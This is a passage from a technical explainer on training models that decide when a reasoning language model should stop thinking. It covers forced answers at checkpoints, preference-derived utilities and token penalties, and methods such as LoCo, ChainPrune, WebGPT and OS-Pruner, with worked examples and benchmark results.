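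QwQ-32B did so in 34 percent of its answers under one rule and 23 percent under the other, averaged over five benchmarks. For a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, the rates were 16 and 28 percent. For Qwen3-14B and a smaller DeepSeek model, they were below 3 percent. It never happened when the reasoner had ended its chain by itself. The rate was highest after early cuts. For the larger DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, it was about 40 percent when the cut removed at least nine tenths of the chain. This matters for training data because every chain contributes early prefixes.

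The text before the second token resembled reasoning. It contained almost all the occurrences of "Wait" and tended to be longer when the cut had removed more of the chain. A label based on such an answer treats reasoning done after the cut as if it were part of the prefix. This later reasoning appears to improve accuracy. On 99 competition problems where the larger DeepSeek model had continued reasoning, 91.9 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 79.8 percent when Koh and colleagues suppressed most of the continuation.

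They compared several corrections on that model:

| Change to the forced stop | Answers with a second end-of-reasoning token | Accuracy | Answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 73.3% | 1,252 |
| Phrase announcing the answer, before the token | 0.1% | 74.6% | 444 |
| Opening of an answer box, after the token | 1.6% | 74.2% | 136 |
| Token inserted twice | 4.4% | 73.3% | 761 |
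| Stronger attention to the token | 3.8% | 75.1% | 667 |
| Ban on writing the token again | 0% | 69.4% | 2,189 |

The attention method changes the reasoner's internal computation by raising the weight that the network gives to the inserted token when it computes each token of the answer. Adding a phrase before the inserted token changes only the text, and it worked at least as well at preventing a second one. Banning a second token removes the symptom but makes the problem worse, because the reasoner keeps reasoning and can't close it. Counting second tokens can therefore miss continued reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues instead search the answer for typical reasoning words.

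A strict length limit is another remedy. Brown and colleagues allow only 16 tokens, which leaves no room for further reasoning, and Dong and colleagues stop at the first line break after the answer begins, or after 48 tokens. But if the deployed reasoner may write out a solution before its answer, a short limit can cause the opposite error, where a prefix is labeled incomplete even though the reasoner would have answered correctly from it.

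### Checking the request for an answer

The wording of the request can also change the result. Brown and colleagues tested a method that makes Qwen3-4B's end-of-reasoning token more probable. Accuracy was 93.5 percent when the model answered freely, but 87.1 percent when the software opened an answer box right after the token. The box did no such harm to the DeepSeek model in the table above, so a request that works for one model needs to be tested again on the next. The safest approach is to label with the same request and length limit that the finished system will use.

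Carlon and colleagues show how to validate forced answers. They worked mainly with multiple-choice questions, where software can close the reasoning and pick the most probable answer letter without the reasoner writing anything. At the end of complete chains, that letter matched the reasoner's own answer in 98.3 to 100 percent of cases.

A match at the end of a chain doesn't show that the method works in the middle, where there is no natural answer to compare with. Carlon and colleagues therefore replaced the prefix with other text of the same length. With Qwen3-14B's original prefixes, 52 percent of the forced answers were correct. This fell to 43 percent with the prefix's tokens shuffled, 39 percent with random tokens and 34 percent with reasoning from another question. The forced answer thus depends on the content of the prefix, and coherent but irrelevant reasoning lowers accuracy more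 than random tokens do.

Carlon and colleagues also built artificial chains in which the answer appears either at the start or only after 64 tokens. When the chains were cut off at 64 tokens, forced answers were 100 percent correct if the answer had appeared at the start and 25 percent correct if it had not yet appeared, which is chance level with four options. Even so, they list the effect of the request on unfinished prefixes as a limitation. Their remedy is to repeat the measurement with different requests and with short written answers, and to check whether the conclusions hold.

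Converting between text and tokens is a smaller source of error. If software stores a prefix as text and later converts it back to tokens, they may differ from the ones the reasoner generated. Carlon and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by storing the tokens themselves.

### Checkpoint spacing and the last answer

Stability only means that no checkpoint recorded a change. If there had been no checkpoint between 1,235 and 1,573 tokens in the pie-chart chain, the first answer of 107 would have counted as stable. With at most 40 checkpoints in a chain of 8,192 tokens, the average gap is about 200 tokens, so the label can miss a brief change of answer. Adding checkpoints can only move the first appearance of the final answer earlier, but it can move the start of stability in either direction. Brown and colleagues expect denser checkpoints to locate that start more precisely. StreamStop's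 interval of 16 tokens comes closer to this but requires many more forced answers.

Late checkpoints also come from an unusual set of questions. In Carlon and colleagues' data, only 19 percent of Qwen3-14B's chains on graduate-level science questions were still running after 8,192 tokens. A stop model trained on every checkpoint gets many examples from these long chains and few from short ones. Capping the number of checkpoints per chain, as Brown and colleagues do at 40, limits this imbalance.

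Most of the labels need a reference answer for the full chain. This can be the answer the reasoner gives on its own after finishing. Brown and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, instead force an answer at the end, so that early and final answers have the same format and differ only in how much reasoning came before them. Carlon and colleagues found high agreement rates, which suggests that this choice hardly matters for multiple-choice questions when the chain is complete.

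In Brown and colleagues' training data, 45.9 percent of chains reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, so their "last" answer came from unfinished reasoning. An answer that looks stable up to the limit may still change soon after it. How unfinished chains are scored also affects measured accuracy. On 144 development problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 78.0 percent when unfinished chains counted as wrong and 86.1 percent when they had to give an answer. If unfinished chains count as wrong, a stop model raises measured accuracy whenever it extracts a correct answer from a chain that would have hit the limit, even if a forced answer at the limit would have been just as good. Longer limits reduce this problem, and reporting accuracy under both scoring methods shows how much of a gain comes from the limit.

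## Learning from preferences between partial answers

All of these labels require software to check whether two answers match. This check doesn't work for a letter or a piece of advice, because there is no answer key and two good drafts rarely match.

Preference comparisons can replace the labels. A person or another language model compares the forced answers from two checkpoints of the same reasoning chain, presented in random order, and picks the better one.

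### From choices to utilities

Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter to recover a deposit. Software makes the model write letter A after 200 reasoning tokens, B after 1,000 and C after 2,000. Judges prefer B to A in 80 percent of comparisons and C to B in 55 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B's utility exceeds A's by ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and C's exceeds B's by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If A's utility is 0, B's is 1.39 and C's is 1.59.

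Few checkpoints will ever get enough judgements for such percentages. The usual solution is to train a network that outputs a utility u for each prefix, with this loss for every comparison:

−log sigmoid(u_preferred − u_other)

The network learns from all chains together, so one judgement per pair can be enough. Neighbouring checkpoints often lead to nearly the same answer, so judges need the option of a tie. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) treated each tie as a 50 percent preference for each answer.

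Setting A's utility to 0 was arbitrary. Within one chain, the choice has no effect because only differences in utility matter. But judges never compare answers to different questions, so the zero point can differ between questions, and a rule such as "stop when the utility exceeds 1" would mean different things for different questions. A stop model therefore has to use differences in utility within a chain.

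### A token price in the same units

Whether C's letter justifies using 1,000 more tokens than B's depends on the penalty per token, which must be in the same units as the utilities. A gap of one unit means that judges prefer the better answer 73 percent of the time, since sigmoid(1) = 0.73. If an operator would use up to 1,000 extra tokens for an improvement of that size, the penalty is 0.001 per token.

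| Checkpoint | Reasoning tokens | Utility | Token cost | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| B | 1,000 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| C | 2,000 | 1.59 | 2.00 | −0.41 |

B is the best place to stop. Adding 5 to every utility would raise the whole last column by 5 and leave B ahead.

The scale of the utilities depends on how consistent the judges are. Suppose half of all choices were random clicks. B's letter would then beat A's in 65 percent of comparisons instead of 80, and C's would beat B's in 52.5 percent instead of 55. The utilities would shrink to 0, 0.62 and 0.72, and with a penalty of 0.001, A would become the best place to stop, even though the letters are the same.

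The penalty per token therefore has to shrink with the utilities. One way to set it is to ask the same judges whether they prefer A's letter at once or B's after a wait, and find the wait at which they split evenly. Suppose this wait corresponds to 1,390 tokens. For the careful judges, the penalty is 1.39/1,390 = 0.001. Random clicks don't change the wait at which judges split evenly, so the penalty for the careless judges is 0.62/1,390, or about 0.00045, and B is again the best place to stop.

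The penalty for waiting also has to be subtracted. In StreamStop, Oh and Lee instead multiply the value of a stop by a discount factor for each checkpoint of waiting. This works for their labels because an action that doesn't match the reference has a value of zero. It fails for utilities learned from comparisons, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but can change the decision. With a factor of 0.9, B is worth 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25 and C is worth 0.81 × 1.59 = 1.29, so C wins. After adding 5 to every utility, B is worth 5.75 and C is worth 5.34, so B wins.

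### What the judge compares

So far the judge has compared finished answers, but the judge could also compare pieces of unfinished reasoning, or two continuations from the same point. The pen problem from the first section illustrates how these comparisons differ.

| What the judge sees | Example | What the choice measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers from two checkpoints | 45 from checkpoint 1, 36 from checkpoint 2 | Which stop gave the better answer |
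| Unfinished reasoning | The first paragraph alone, or the first two | Which text looks more promising |
| Two continuations of one prefix | After checkpoint 2, answering 36 at once, or writing two more paragraphs and answering 42 | Which way of continuing turned out better |

Finished answers are best for training a stop model because the judge doesn't have to follow the reasoning, and its judgment measures the value of stopping at the checkpoint where the answer was given. It doesn't measure the value of reasoning further, so the stop model also needs answers from later checkpoints.

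Unfinished reasoning requires a forecast. A judge has to guess where the text is heading, and may reward a confident tone instead. (Comparisons of single reasoning steps have the same difficulty.)

Comparing continuations comes closest to the actual decision of whether to stop reasoning, because both options start from the same text. But each continuation is only one sample, and another attempt at two more paragraphs might have ended with 36.

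### Reward models and unfinished text

Human judgements are expensive, so developers usually train a reward model on them and use it to score new responses. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a model can fail when applied to prefixes. The paper studied systems in which a reward model influences each token that a language model writes, and so has to score responses that have barely begun.

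The proof relies on the training loss containing only the scores of complete responses, so any score for an incomplete response fits the training data equally well. In an extreme case, the reward model could give 0 to every incomplete response and a meaningful score only at the last token. It would fit the human choices perfectly but give no guidance before the end.

Rashid and colleagues fix this by training on prefixes too. If judges preferred one response to another, the first i tokens of the winner count as preferred to the first i tokens of the loser, for every length i. They concede that people find it hard to compare fragments, but these labels don't require anyone to do so. With unlimited data, the score gap between two prefixes gives the probability that the first one's full response beats the second one's, so a prefix's score predicts how good the finished response will be.

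Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured how far ordinary reward models are from this ideal. They define score consistency as the requirement that the better of two complete responses also scores higher at every earlier length. On a dataset of dialogues, reward models scored the better response higher in only 57 percent of pairs after 5 tokens and 60 percent after 50. This is better than chance, and some of the shortfall is unavoidable because five tokens rarely reveal which response will be better.

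The inherited labels also have a weakness, because a fragment that leads to the better response often doesn't look better yet. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges to compare the fragments. The two models agreed with the inherited label less than 45 percent of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65 percent after 50 tokens.

Their method, SP-PRM, tries to respect both criteria. It cuts each pair of responses at random lengths and lets the fragments inherit the label. A second reward model, trained on full responses, then scores the two fragments. If it disagrees with the inherited label, SP-PRM discards the pair. Otherwise, the pair gets a weight of 1/H, where H is the entropy of the second model's preference:

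H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here p is the sigmoid of the score gap. A gap of 2 gives a weight of 2.7, and a gap of 0.2 gives about 1.5, so clearer preferences count more. Across dialogue, summarisation and reasoning tasks, SP-PRM improved the GPT-4 ratings of existing search methods by 3.6 to 10.3 percent. The filter relies on a model whose training does not ensure that it scores fragments sensibly, but Xie and colleagues found that such models agreed with the GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judges more than 65 percent of the time at all lengths.

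Neither repair is enough for a stop model, because both compare prefixes of equal length from different responses. A stop model has to compare a shorter and a longer prefix of the same chain. These lead to the same final answer, so they get the same label. Forcing an answer after each prefix avoids this problem because it produces a complete response that an ordinary reward model can score.

Another dispute is over how to value a prefix that can lead to either a good or a bad response. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise inherited labels, including those in their own earlier method. Suppose the best response to a question shares its opening with two poor ones, and a mediocre response has a different opening. The data compare the mediocre response with each of the other three, and it loses to the best one and beats both poor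 ones. The shared opening therefore wins only one of three comparisons and scores lower than the mediocre response's opening, even though it can lead to the best response.

Averaging over sampled continuations can have the same effect. A prefix that is equally likely to lead to a response worth 6 or one worth −6 averages 0, so it scores lower than a prefix that always leads to a response worth 4. Rashid and colleagues therefore propose scoring a prefix by its best possible completion, which is 6 in this example.

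That makes sense for a system that chooses every token and can steer towards the best completion. A stop model can't steer, so if it lets the reasoner continue from this opening to the end, the result is worth 6 half of the time and −6 the other half. The average is therefore the better starting point for a stop model attached to an unchanged reasoner, though stopping at the right point along the way may give a better result than the average.

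### What a preference between segments expresses

If judges do compare pieces of reasoning, it matters what their preferences are based on. Researchers who study learning from preferences call a stretch of behaviour, such as a few moves in a game, a segment. They usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) argues that people instead prefer the segment with lower regret, which measures how far the choices in a segment fell short of the best ones available.

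In their illustration, an agent moves across a grid and every step costs 1 until it reaches a goal. Two segments start in the same square and take two steps each, so both have a partial return of −2. One heads straight for the goal and has a regret of 0. The other ends two steps further away than it began, which gives it a regret of 4: two wasted steps and two more to make up for them. The two assumptions predict different choices:

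- Partial return: P(1 preferred to 2) = sigmoid(return_1 − return_2)
- Regret: P(1 preferred to 2) = sigmoid(regret_2 − regret_1)

Partial return predicts an even split here, while regret predicts that nearly everyone prefers the direct route.

Reasoning is similar, because a paragraph brings no reward until there is an answer. In the pen problem, the second paragraph applies the offer correctly and the fourth misreads it, but both use 100 tokens. Partial return again predicts that judges will split evenly between them, although any judge who understands the problem would choose the second. Regret explains such comparisons more plausibly. Earlier experiments by Knox and several of the same colleagues also found that regret fits human choices better, though these researchers don't regard it as universally correct.

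The two accounts mostly agree about finished answers. Knox and colleagues note that they make the same prediction if both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two forced answers to one question meet the first two conditions but still involve chance, because the stop model can't control what the reasoner writes next. In the pen chain, continuing after checkpoint 2 led to the wrong answer, so comparing final answers favors stopping there. Regret depends instead on the expected result of another check at that moment, which was only slightly worse than stopping if such checks are usually harmless. A "stop" label from a single pair of answers therefore partly reflects luck, which averages out only over many chains.

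A more serious consequence of confusing regret with reward is that, if choices express regret, a network trained on them learns what Knox and colleagues call the optimal advantage. This is the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same situation, so the best action scores 0 and all others score below 0. A stop model can use these scores directly by choosing whichever of "stop" and "continue" scores higher.

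Comparisons between segments of equal length don't reveal a constant added to every step's score. The constant is harmless when each checkpoint has a single utility, but it changes when the system learns to stop if an engineer treats the scores as rewards and adds them up over a whole chain. Suppose the network's scores are all 0.1 too high. Two ten-paragraph segments each gain 1, so the predicted preference between them is unchanged. But a chain of 40 paragraphs gains 4 while a chain of 10 gains 1, so a system trained to maximise the total would learn to keep reasoning. If the scores were 0.1 too low, it would learn to stop at once.

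Knox and colleagues observed this in small simulated grids with artificial preferences. Agents avoided ending the task if they could go around a loop with a positive total score, and sought to end it if every loop had a negative total. The researchers then added segments that continue past the end of the task, where every further step earns 0. This anchors the scale and greatly improved results when they used the learned scores as rewards, but it did not entirely remove the bias.

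### LoCo: comparing continuations of one prefix

*Think Less, Locally* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents LoCo, the most complete use of preferences at a fixed point in the reasoning. LoCo trains the reasoner rather than a separate stop model. The reasoner is a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, trained on data from its own reasoning chains on mathematics problems.

1. The reasoner writes three chains per question, and LoCo keeps the shortest correct one.
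2. Software looks for paragraphs after which the reasoner may be overthinking. It computes the reasoner's confidence in each paragraph, defined as the average probability of the most likely next token. It flags a paragraph if this confidence is in the lowest quarter and has changed sharply since the previous paragraph.
3. A larger language model reads the prefix and the next paragraph, and decides whether that paragraph repeats established work, makes progress or gives the final answer. Only the first case stays in the data.
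4. LoCo freezes the prefix at this point, and the reasoner writes eight new continuations from it.
5. The shortest continuation that reaches the correct answer becomes the preferred one, and the original continuation becomes the rejected one. The pair stays only if it saves at least 300 tokens, with at most three pairs per question.

The third step matters because low confidence can also mean that a problem is hard. The fifth step needs an answer key, so LoCo doesn't solve the problem of the tenant's letter. Both continuations come from chains that end correctly, and LoCo always prefers the shorter one, without any human judgment.

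To train on these pairs, Yuan and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model without a separate reward model. For a prefix x, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

−log sigmoid(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant, 0.1 in LoCo. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β log(π/π_ref) as the utility. The full utility has another term that depends only on the prefix, but this term cancels because both continuations share the prefix.

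At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the short continuation by 5 and lowers that of the long one by 5, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

On five mathematics benchmarks, LoCo shortened the output by 41.7 to 45.4 percent. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, from 91.9 to 91.8 percent. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 50.8 to 54.2 percent while the average length fell from 13,493 to 7,364 tokens. The model also wrote 23.4 to 36.3 percent fewer tokens on programming tasks, although it was trained only on mathematics.

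Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The three values in each cell are for AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025:

| Source of the training pairs | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LoCo | 41.7%, 45.4%, 45.2% | +1.3, +3.3, +2.5 |
| Shortest and longest complete correct chains | 5.2%, 11.1%, 15.8% | +0.6, +3.3, +2.5 |
| Random cut points | 41.5%, 41.6%, 39.5% | −1.9, −2.5, +0.8 |
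| Preferred continuations written by GPT-5.4 | 35.0%, 31.8%, 36.0% | +0.3, +2.1, +1.7 |

Freezing the prefix and regenerating from it shortens the output most. The search for overthinking seems to add little to this reduction, since random cut points shorten the output almost as much. This is plausible because the shortest of eight attempts will often be much shorter than the original, even where the original was not redundant. The search appears to protect accuracy instead, by avoiding cuts where the model still needs to reason. The evidence for this is weaker, because these benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each and accuracy varied by several points between runs.

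### When length decides the comparison

A rule that always prefers the shorter text can make a model worse at reasoning. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a DPO recipe from the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, which prefers the shortest correct chain and rejects longer ones, correct or not. Applied to the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that LoCo uses, the recipe lowered accuracy from 54.8 to 51.3 percent on AIME 2024 and from 31.3 to 17.0 percent on programming problems. On AIME 2024, the reasoning also became choppier rather than simpler, with fewer tokens per chain but more separate steps (306 instead of 253).

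Pan and colleagues attribute the damage to the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two continuations. If training lowers the log-probability of the short chain by 20 and that of the long one by 30, the difference is still 10 and the loss is still 0.31. Training has therefore reduced the loss, even though the model has become less likely to write either chain, including the correct short one. Pan and colleagues observed both probabilities falling when the two chains were similar.

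ChainPrune adds a term to the loss, −λ log π(y⁺|x), which penalises the model when the preferred chain becomes less probable. With the same training pairs, this term raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 55.8 percent and slightly shortened the chains. The full method also improves the pairs by merging equivalent steps from 16 sampled chains into a tree and searching the tree for correct paths that are short in both tokens and steps. It reached 58.3 percent accuracy.

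LoCo uses no such extra term and shows no comparable loss, even in the variant that compares the shortest and longest complete chains, so preferring shorter text is not harmful in itself. LoCo trains a small set of added weights, while Pan and colleagues retrain the whole model. The training pairs also differ, so it is unclear which difference matters. Training a separate stop model avoids the risk of this loss.

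Judges tend to err in the opposite direction, since people and language models often favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. If judges choose the longer of two equally good letters 60 percent of the time, length alone accounts for a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. That is twice the gap between B and C in the tenant example, so C's letter might be worse than B's and win only because it is longer.

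If the judge sees the reasoning, this bias favours late stops. If the judge sees only the answers, the bias can favour early stops, because a model cut off early may continue reasoning in its answer and make it longer, as Koh and colleagues found. Limiting answer length reduces the problem. Another option is to include a term for the length difference when fitting the utilities and leave it out when using them, though this can overcorrect if the longer answers really are better.

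### Human comparisons and the end of a web search

WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, is an early case in which human comparisons of final answers could influence when a model stops gathering information. Versions of GPT-3 answered questions using a text-based browser, with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The command "End: Answer" ended the search, and the model then wrote an answer from the quotes it had collected. People made about 21,500 comparisons between such answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. As in the tenant example, a one-point gap in reward corresponds to a 73 percent preference for the higher-scoring answer.

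Nakano and colleagues trained one version of the browsing model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher reward. The reward was the reward model's score for the final answer, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Human judgements of the answer therefore shaped how the model learned to use the command to end the search. But the reward included no penalty for searching, so the model had no incentive to stop when more searching no longer helped. Only limits on the number of actions and the length of the quotes prevented endless searches. After each search, the model also answered 15 more times from the same quotes, so most training rounds involved no decision to stop.

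The main WebGPT models did not use this training. They imitated about 6,000 human demonstrations, including when the person ended the search. For each question they produced 4, 16 or 64 answers, and the reward model selected the best. Compared with answers from imitation alone, people preferred the best of 64 answers 68 percent of the time and answers from reinforcement learning 58 percent of the time. Imitation therefore determined when each search ended, and the human comparisons only helped to choose among finished searches.

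No published system appears to use a separate stop model trained on human comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues sort early-stopping methods by the signal they use, such as internal states, agreement between forced answers, token probabilities, or a direct question about whether the reasoning is sufficient. Human comparisons are not among these signals, although a survey organised this way could overlook how a method was trained.

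Researchers have built the parts separately. StreamStop has a separate stop model that needs no answer key, WebGPT has a reward model that turns human choices into utilities for finished answers, and LoCo has comparisons that start from a fixed prefix. Combining the first two would mean replacing StreamStop's agreement labels with utilities and its discount factor with a penalty subtracted for each token. The main obstacle may be the number of judgements needed. Telling a 55 percent preference from an even split takes about 400 comparisons, and preferences between neighbouring checkpoints will often be weaker than that.

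## Training the stop decision on its outcome

Labels and utilities score each checkpoint separately, but a stop model makes its decisions in sequence. It reaches the third checkpoint only if it chose to continue at the first two. A training objective can account for this order by rewarding the stop model based on the answer the whole sequence produces and the number of tokens it uses.

### The expected payoff

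Let p_i be the probability that the stop model outputs "stop" when it reaches checkpoint i. To stop there, it must first continue at every earlier checkpoint, so the probability that the reasoning ends at checkpoint i is

q_i = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_{i−1}) × p_i

At the last checkpoint the chain is over and p is 1, so the values of q add up to 1. The payoff for stopping at checkpoint i is

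r_i = A_i − λL_i

Here A_i is the quality of the forced answer, L_i is the number of reasoning tokens so far, and λ is the penalty per token. With an answer key, A_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its average over many chains is the stop-now accuracy. When λ is 0.0001, using 100 more tokens lowers the payoff as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. Training maximises the expected payoff, which is the sum of q_i × r_i over all checkpoints.

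Suppose a chain has four checkpoints and the token price is 0.0001:

| Tokens so far | Stop-now accuracy | Payoff r | Stop probability p | Probability q of ending here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.180 |
| 1,500 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.216 |

The third checkpoint is the best place to stop, because the last 500 tokens add 0.02 to accuracy but carry a penalty of 0.05. The stop model in the table doesn't always stop there, so its expected payoff is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.504 × 0.75 + 0.216 × 0.72, or about 0.649.

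Training improves the stop model by comparing the payoff for stopping at each checkpoint with the expected payoff for continuing under the current stop probabilities. At 1,000 tokens, the payoff is 0.50 for stopping and 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.741 for continuing, so training lowers the stop probability. At 1,500 tokens, it is 0.75 for stopping and 0.72 for continuing, so training raises the stop probability. If nothing prevents this, the four stop probabilities move towards 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the expected payoff rises towards 0.75.

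A higher penalty per token changes which stop is best. At 0.001, the four payoffs are −0.20, −0.40, −0.60 and −1.08, so the stop model should end the chain at the first checkpoint. That checkpoint is best whenever the penalty is above 0.0006, because each of the two middle stretches of 500 tokens adds 0.30 to accuracy. Below 0.00004, even the last stretch raises the payoff.

### Why saved answers are enough

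Reinforcement learning usually has to try actions to find out their results. A stop model's actions have known results, because the reasoner is frozen and a decision to continue doesn't affect what it writes next. One full chain, with an answer forced at each checkpoint, therefore contains the outcome of every possible stop. Training can add up the expected reward over all checkpoints and directly compute how each weight in the stop model should change, without sampling stop decisions. The saved answers remain valid after each update because only the stop probabilities change.

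The sum is exact only for the recorded chains. These are a sample of what the reasoner could have written, so training still needs many chains to average out the random variation between them.

### The Bellman equation

The best decision at a checkpoint depends on the decisions that will follow. The Bellman equation, a standard tool for such problems, expresses this by defining the value of a prefix in terms of the value of the next one:

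V_i = max{A_i, E[V_{i+1} − λ(L_{i+1} − L_i)]}

Here A_i is the stop-now accuracy of the prefix, and E is an average over everything the reasoner might write before the next checkpoint. The second term in the braces is the continuation value, which is the expected payoff of reasoning further and then stopping at the best later point, minus the penalty for the extra tokens. The rule is to stop when the payoff now is at least the continuation value. Tokens already used would lower both sides equally, so the equation omits them.

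In the example, one can solve the equation backwards from the end, where the value is 0.92. At 1,500 tokens, stopping gives 0.90 and continuing gives 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87, so the reasoner should stop. At 1,000 tokens, stopping gives 0.60 and continuing gives 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. At 500 tokens, stopping gives 0.30 and continuing gives 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, so the reasoner should continue at both points.

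The continuation value accounts for checkpoints after the next one. If accuracy were still 0.30 at 1,000 tokens, a rule based only on the next checkpoint would stop at 500, because continuing to 1,000 would bring no improvement. But continuing to 1,500 tokens would still have a value of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

### How a confidence threshold can fail

Many stop models instead estimate the stop-now accuracy and stop when it reaches a fixed threshold. *OS-Pruner* proves that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even if the threshold rule knows the stop-now accuracy exactly. For any per-token penalty between 0 and 1 and any factor K, there is a stopping problem in which the best policy gets more than K times the reward of the best threshold rule.

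The proof uses two equally common prefixes that give the same low accuracy if the reasoner stops immediately, say 0.01. Suppose each additional token carries a penalty of 0.0001. From the promising prefix, 1,000 more tokens raise accuracy to 0.95, for a net reward of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. From the hopeless prefix, the reasoner writes 10,000 more tokens and ends with a wrong answer, for a net reward of 0 − 1 = −1.

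The best policy continues from the promising prefix and stops at the hopeless one, earning (0.85 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.43 on average. Accuracy is 0.01 at both prefixes, so a threshold rule must make the same choice at both. It earns 0.01 if it always stops and (0.85 − 1) / 2 = −0.075 if it always continues. The best policy earns 43 times as much as the better of these options, and would earn more than 400 times as much if the shared accuracy were 0.001.

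The ratio is so large because the threshold rule earns almost nothing. The actual loss in the example is 0.42. The construction also has no checkpoint after the first decision, whereas a real system could use a token limit to reduce the damage from the hopeless prefix. The best policy also has to tell the two prefixes apart, which a real stop model may not be able to do. The theorem proves that stop-now accuracy alone isn't enough information to decide well, but experiments are needed to measure how much thresholds lose in practice.

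### How OS-Pruner works

OS-Pruner builds its stop model from a trainable copy of the reasoner's last two layers. A linear function turns the copy's activations at the end of a paragraph into a stop probability, and the reasoning then stops at random with that probability. The original layers stay frozen and continue to generate the reasoning. The stop model runs only at paragraph ends, so it can process each new paragraph all at once.

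This design also makes training fast. Activations never depend on later text, so a single pass through a recorded chain gives the stop probabilities at all its checkpoints. The stop model still has many parameters to train, however. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* retrained OS-Pruner on two other reasoners and reported 101 million trained parameters for the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoner and 405 million for the 7-billion-parameter one.

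The training problems came from DeepScaleR-Preview, a set of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 500 held back for validation. For each problem, the reasoner wrote a full chain of reasoning, and software forced it to give a boxed answer after every paragraph. This took four A100 GPUs about four days for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoner and two and a half for gpt-oss-20b. The training data excluded chains that had not ended by 15,000 tokens, so the stop model did not learn from the reasoner's longest attempts.

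### Getting stuck at never stopping

At low token prices, OS-Pruner's training got stuck in a policy that almost always continued to the end. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* explains why. The strength of the training signal at a checkpoint is proportional to

S × p × (1 − p)

where S is the probability of reaching the checkpoint and p is the probability of stopping there. If p is 0.5, then p(1 − p) is 0.25. If p has fallen to 0.001, it is about 0.001, and the signal is 250 times weaker. A stop model that has nearly given up stopping therefore learns very little from checkpoints where stopping would have paid. The opposite collapse is also possible, since a stop model that always stops at the first checkpoint never reaches the later ones.

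*OS-Pruner* keeps the stop probabilities from vanishing by starting with a moderately high penalty per token and lowering it in steps. The high penalty presumably works by discouraging needless reasoning strongly enough. With the DeepSeek reasoner, the stop model first learned to stop later, which raised accuracy sharply. Each reduction in the penalty then raised both accuracy and reasoning length.

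Lowering the penalty may not be enough by itself to prevent the collapse. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* used the same objective and a falling penalty to train a smaller network of about 16 million parameters from random weights. The versions selected on validation data either never stopped, for a payoff of 0.627, or always stopped at once, for 0.181. The researchers had not tuned this procedure. When they started from weights already trained to assess reasoning, one of three runs reached 0.667. That is about the same as their own method, which first trains a network to predict outcomes and then fits the stopping decision. OS-Pruner also starts from trained weights, which may partly explain why it avoids the collapse.

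### OS-Pruner's results

The table gives accuracy and average reasoning tokens at two of the token penalties tested. The software forced a boxed answer in every case, even after full reasoning. DRPO-7B is a version of the DeepSeek reasoner that other researchers had already trained to reason briefly.

| Reasoner and token price | School arithmetic | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
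| DeepSeek 7B, full reasoning | 88.7%, 1,219 | 77.4%, 3,377 | 48.0%, 9,873 |
| Price 0.00001 | 88.3%, 563 | 81.0%, 1,887 | 45.7%, 8,561 |
| Price 0.00005 | 88.0%, 496 | 80.1%, 1,593 | 41.2%, 6,412 |
| gpt-oss-20b, full reasoning | 93.4%, 278 | 92.3%, 1,126 | 67.5%, 6,001 |
| Price 0.00001 | 93.2%, 246 | 92.5%, 1,017 | 65.6%, 5,506 |
| Price 0.00005 | 93.1%, 241 | 91.7%, 916 | 60.7%, 4,460 |
| DRPO-7B, full reasoning | 91.5%, 398 | 85.6%, 1,096 | 44.4%, 4,359 |
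| Price 0.00001 | 91.2%, 330 | 87.1%, 952 | 42.9%, 3,767 |
| Price 0.00005 | 91.2%, 326 | 86.7%, 891 | 39.8%, 2,819 |

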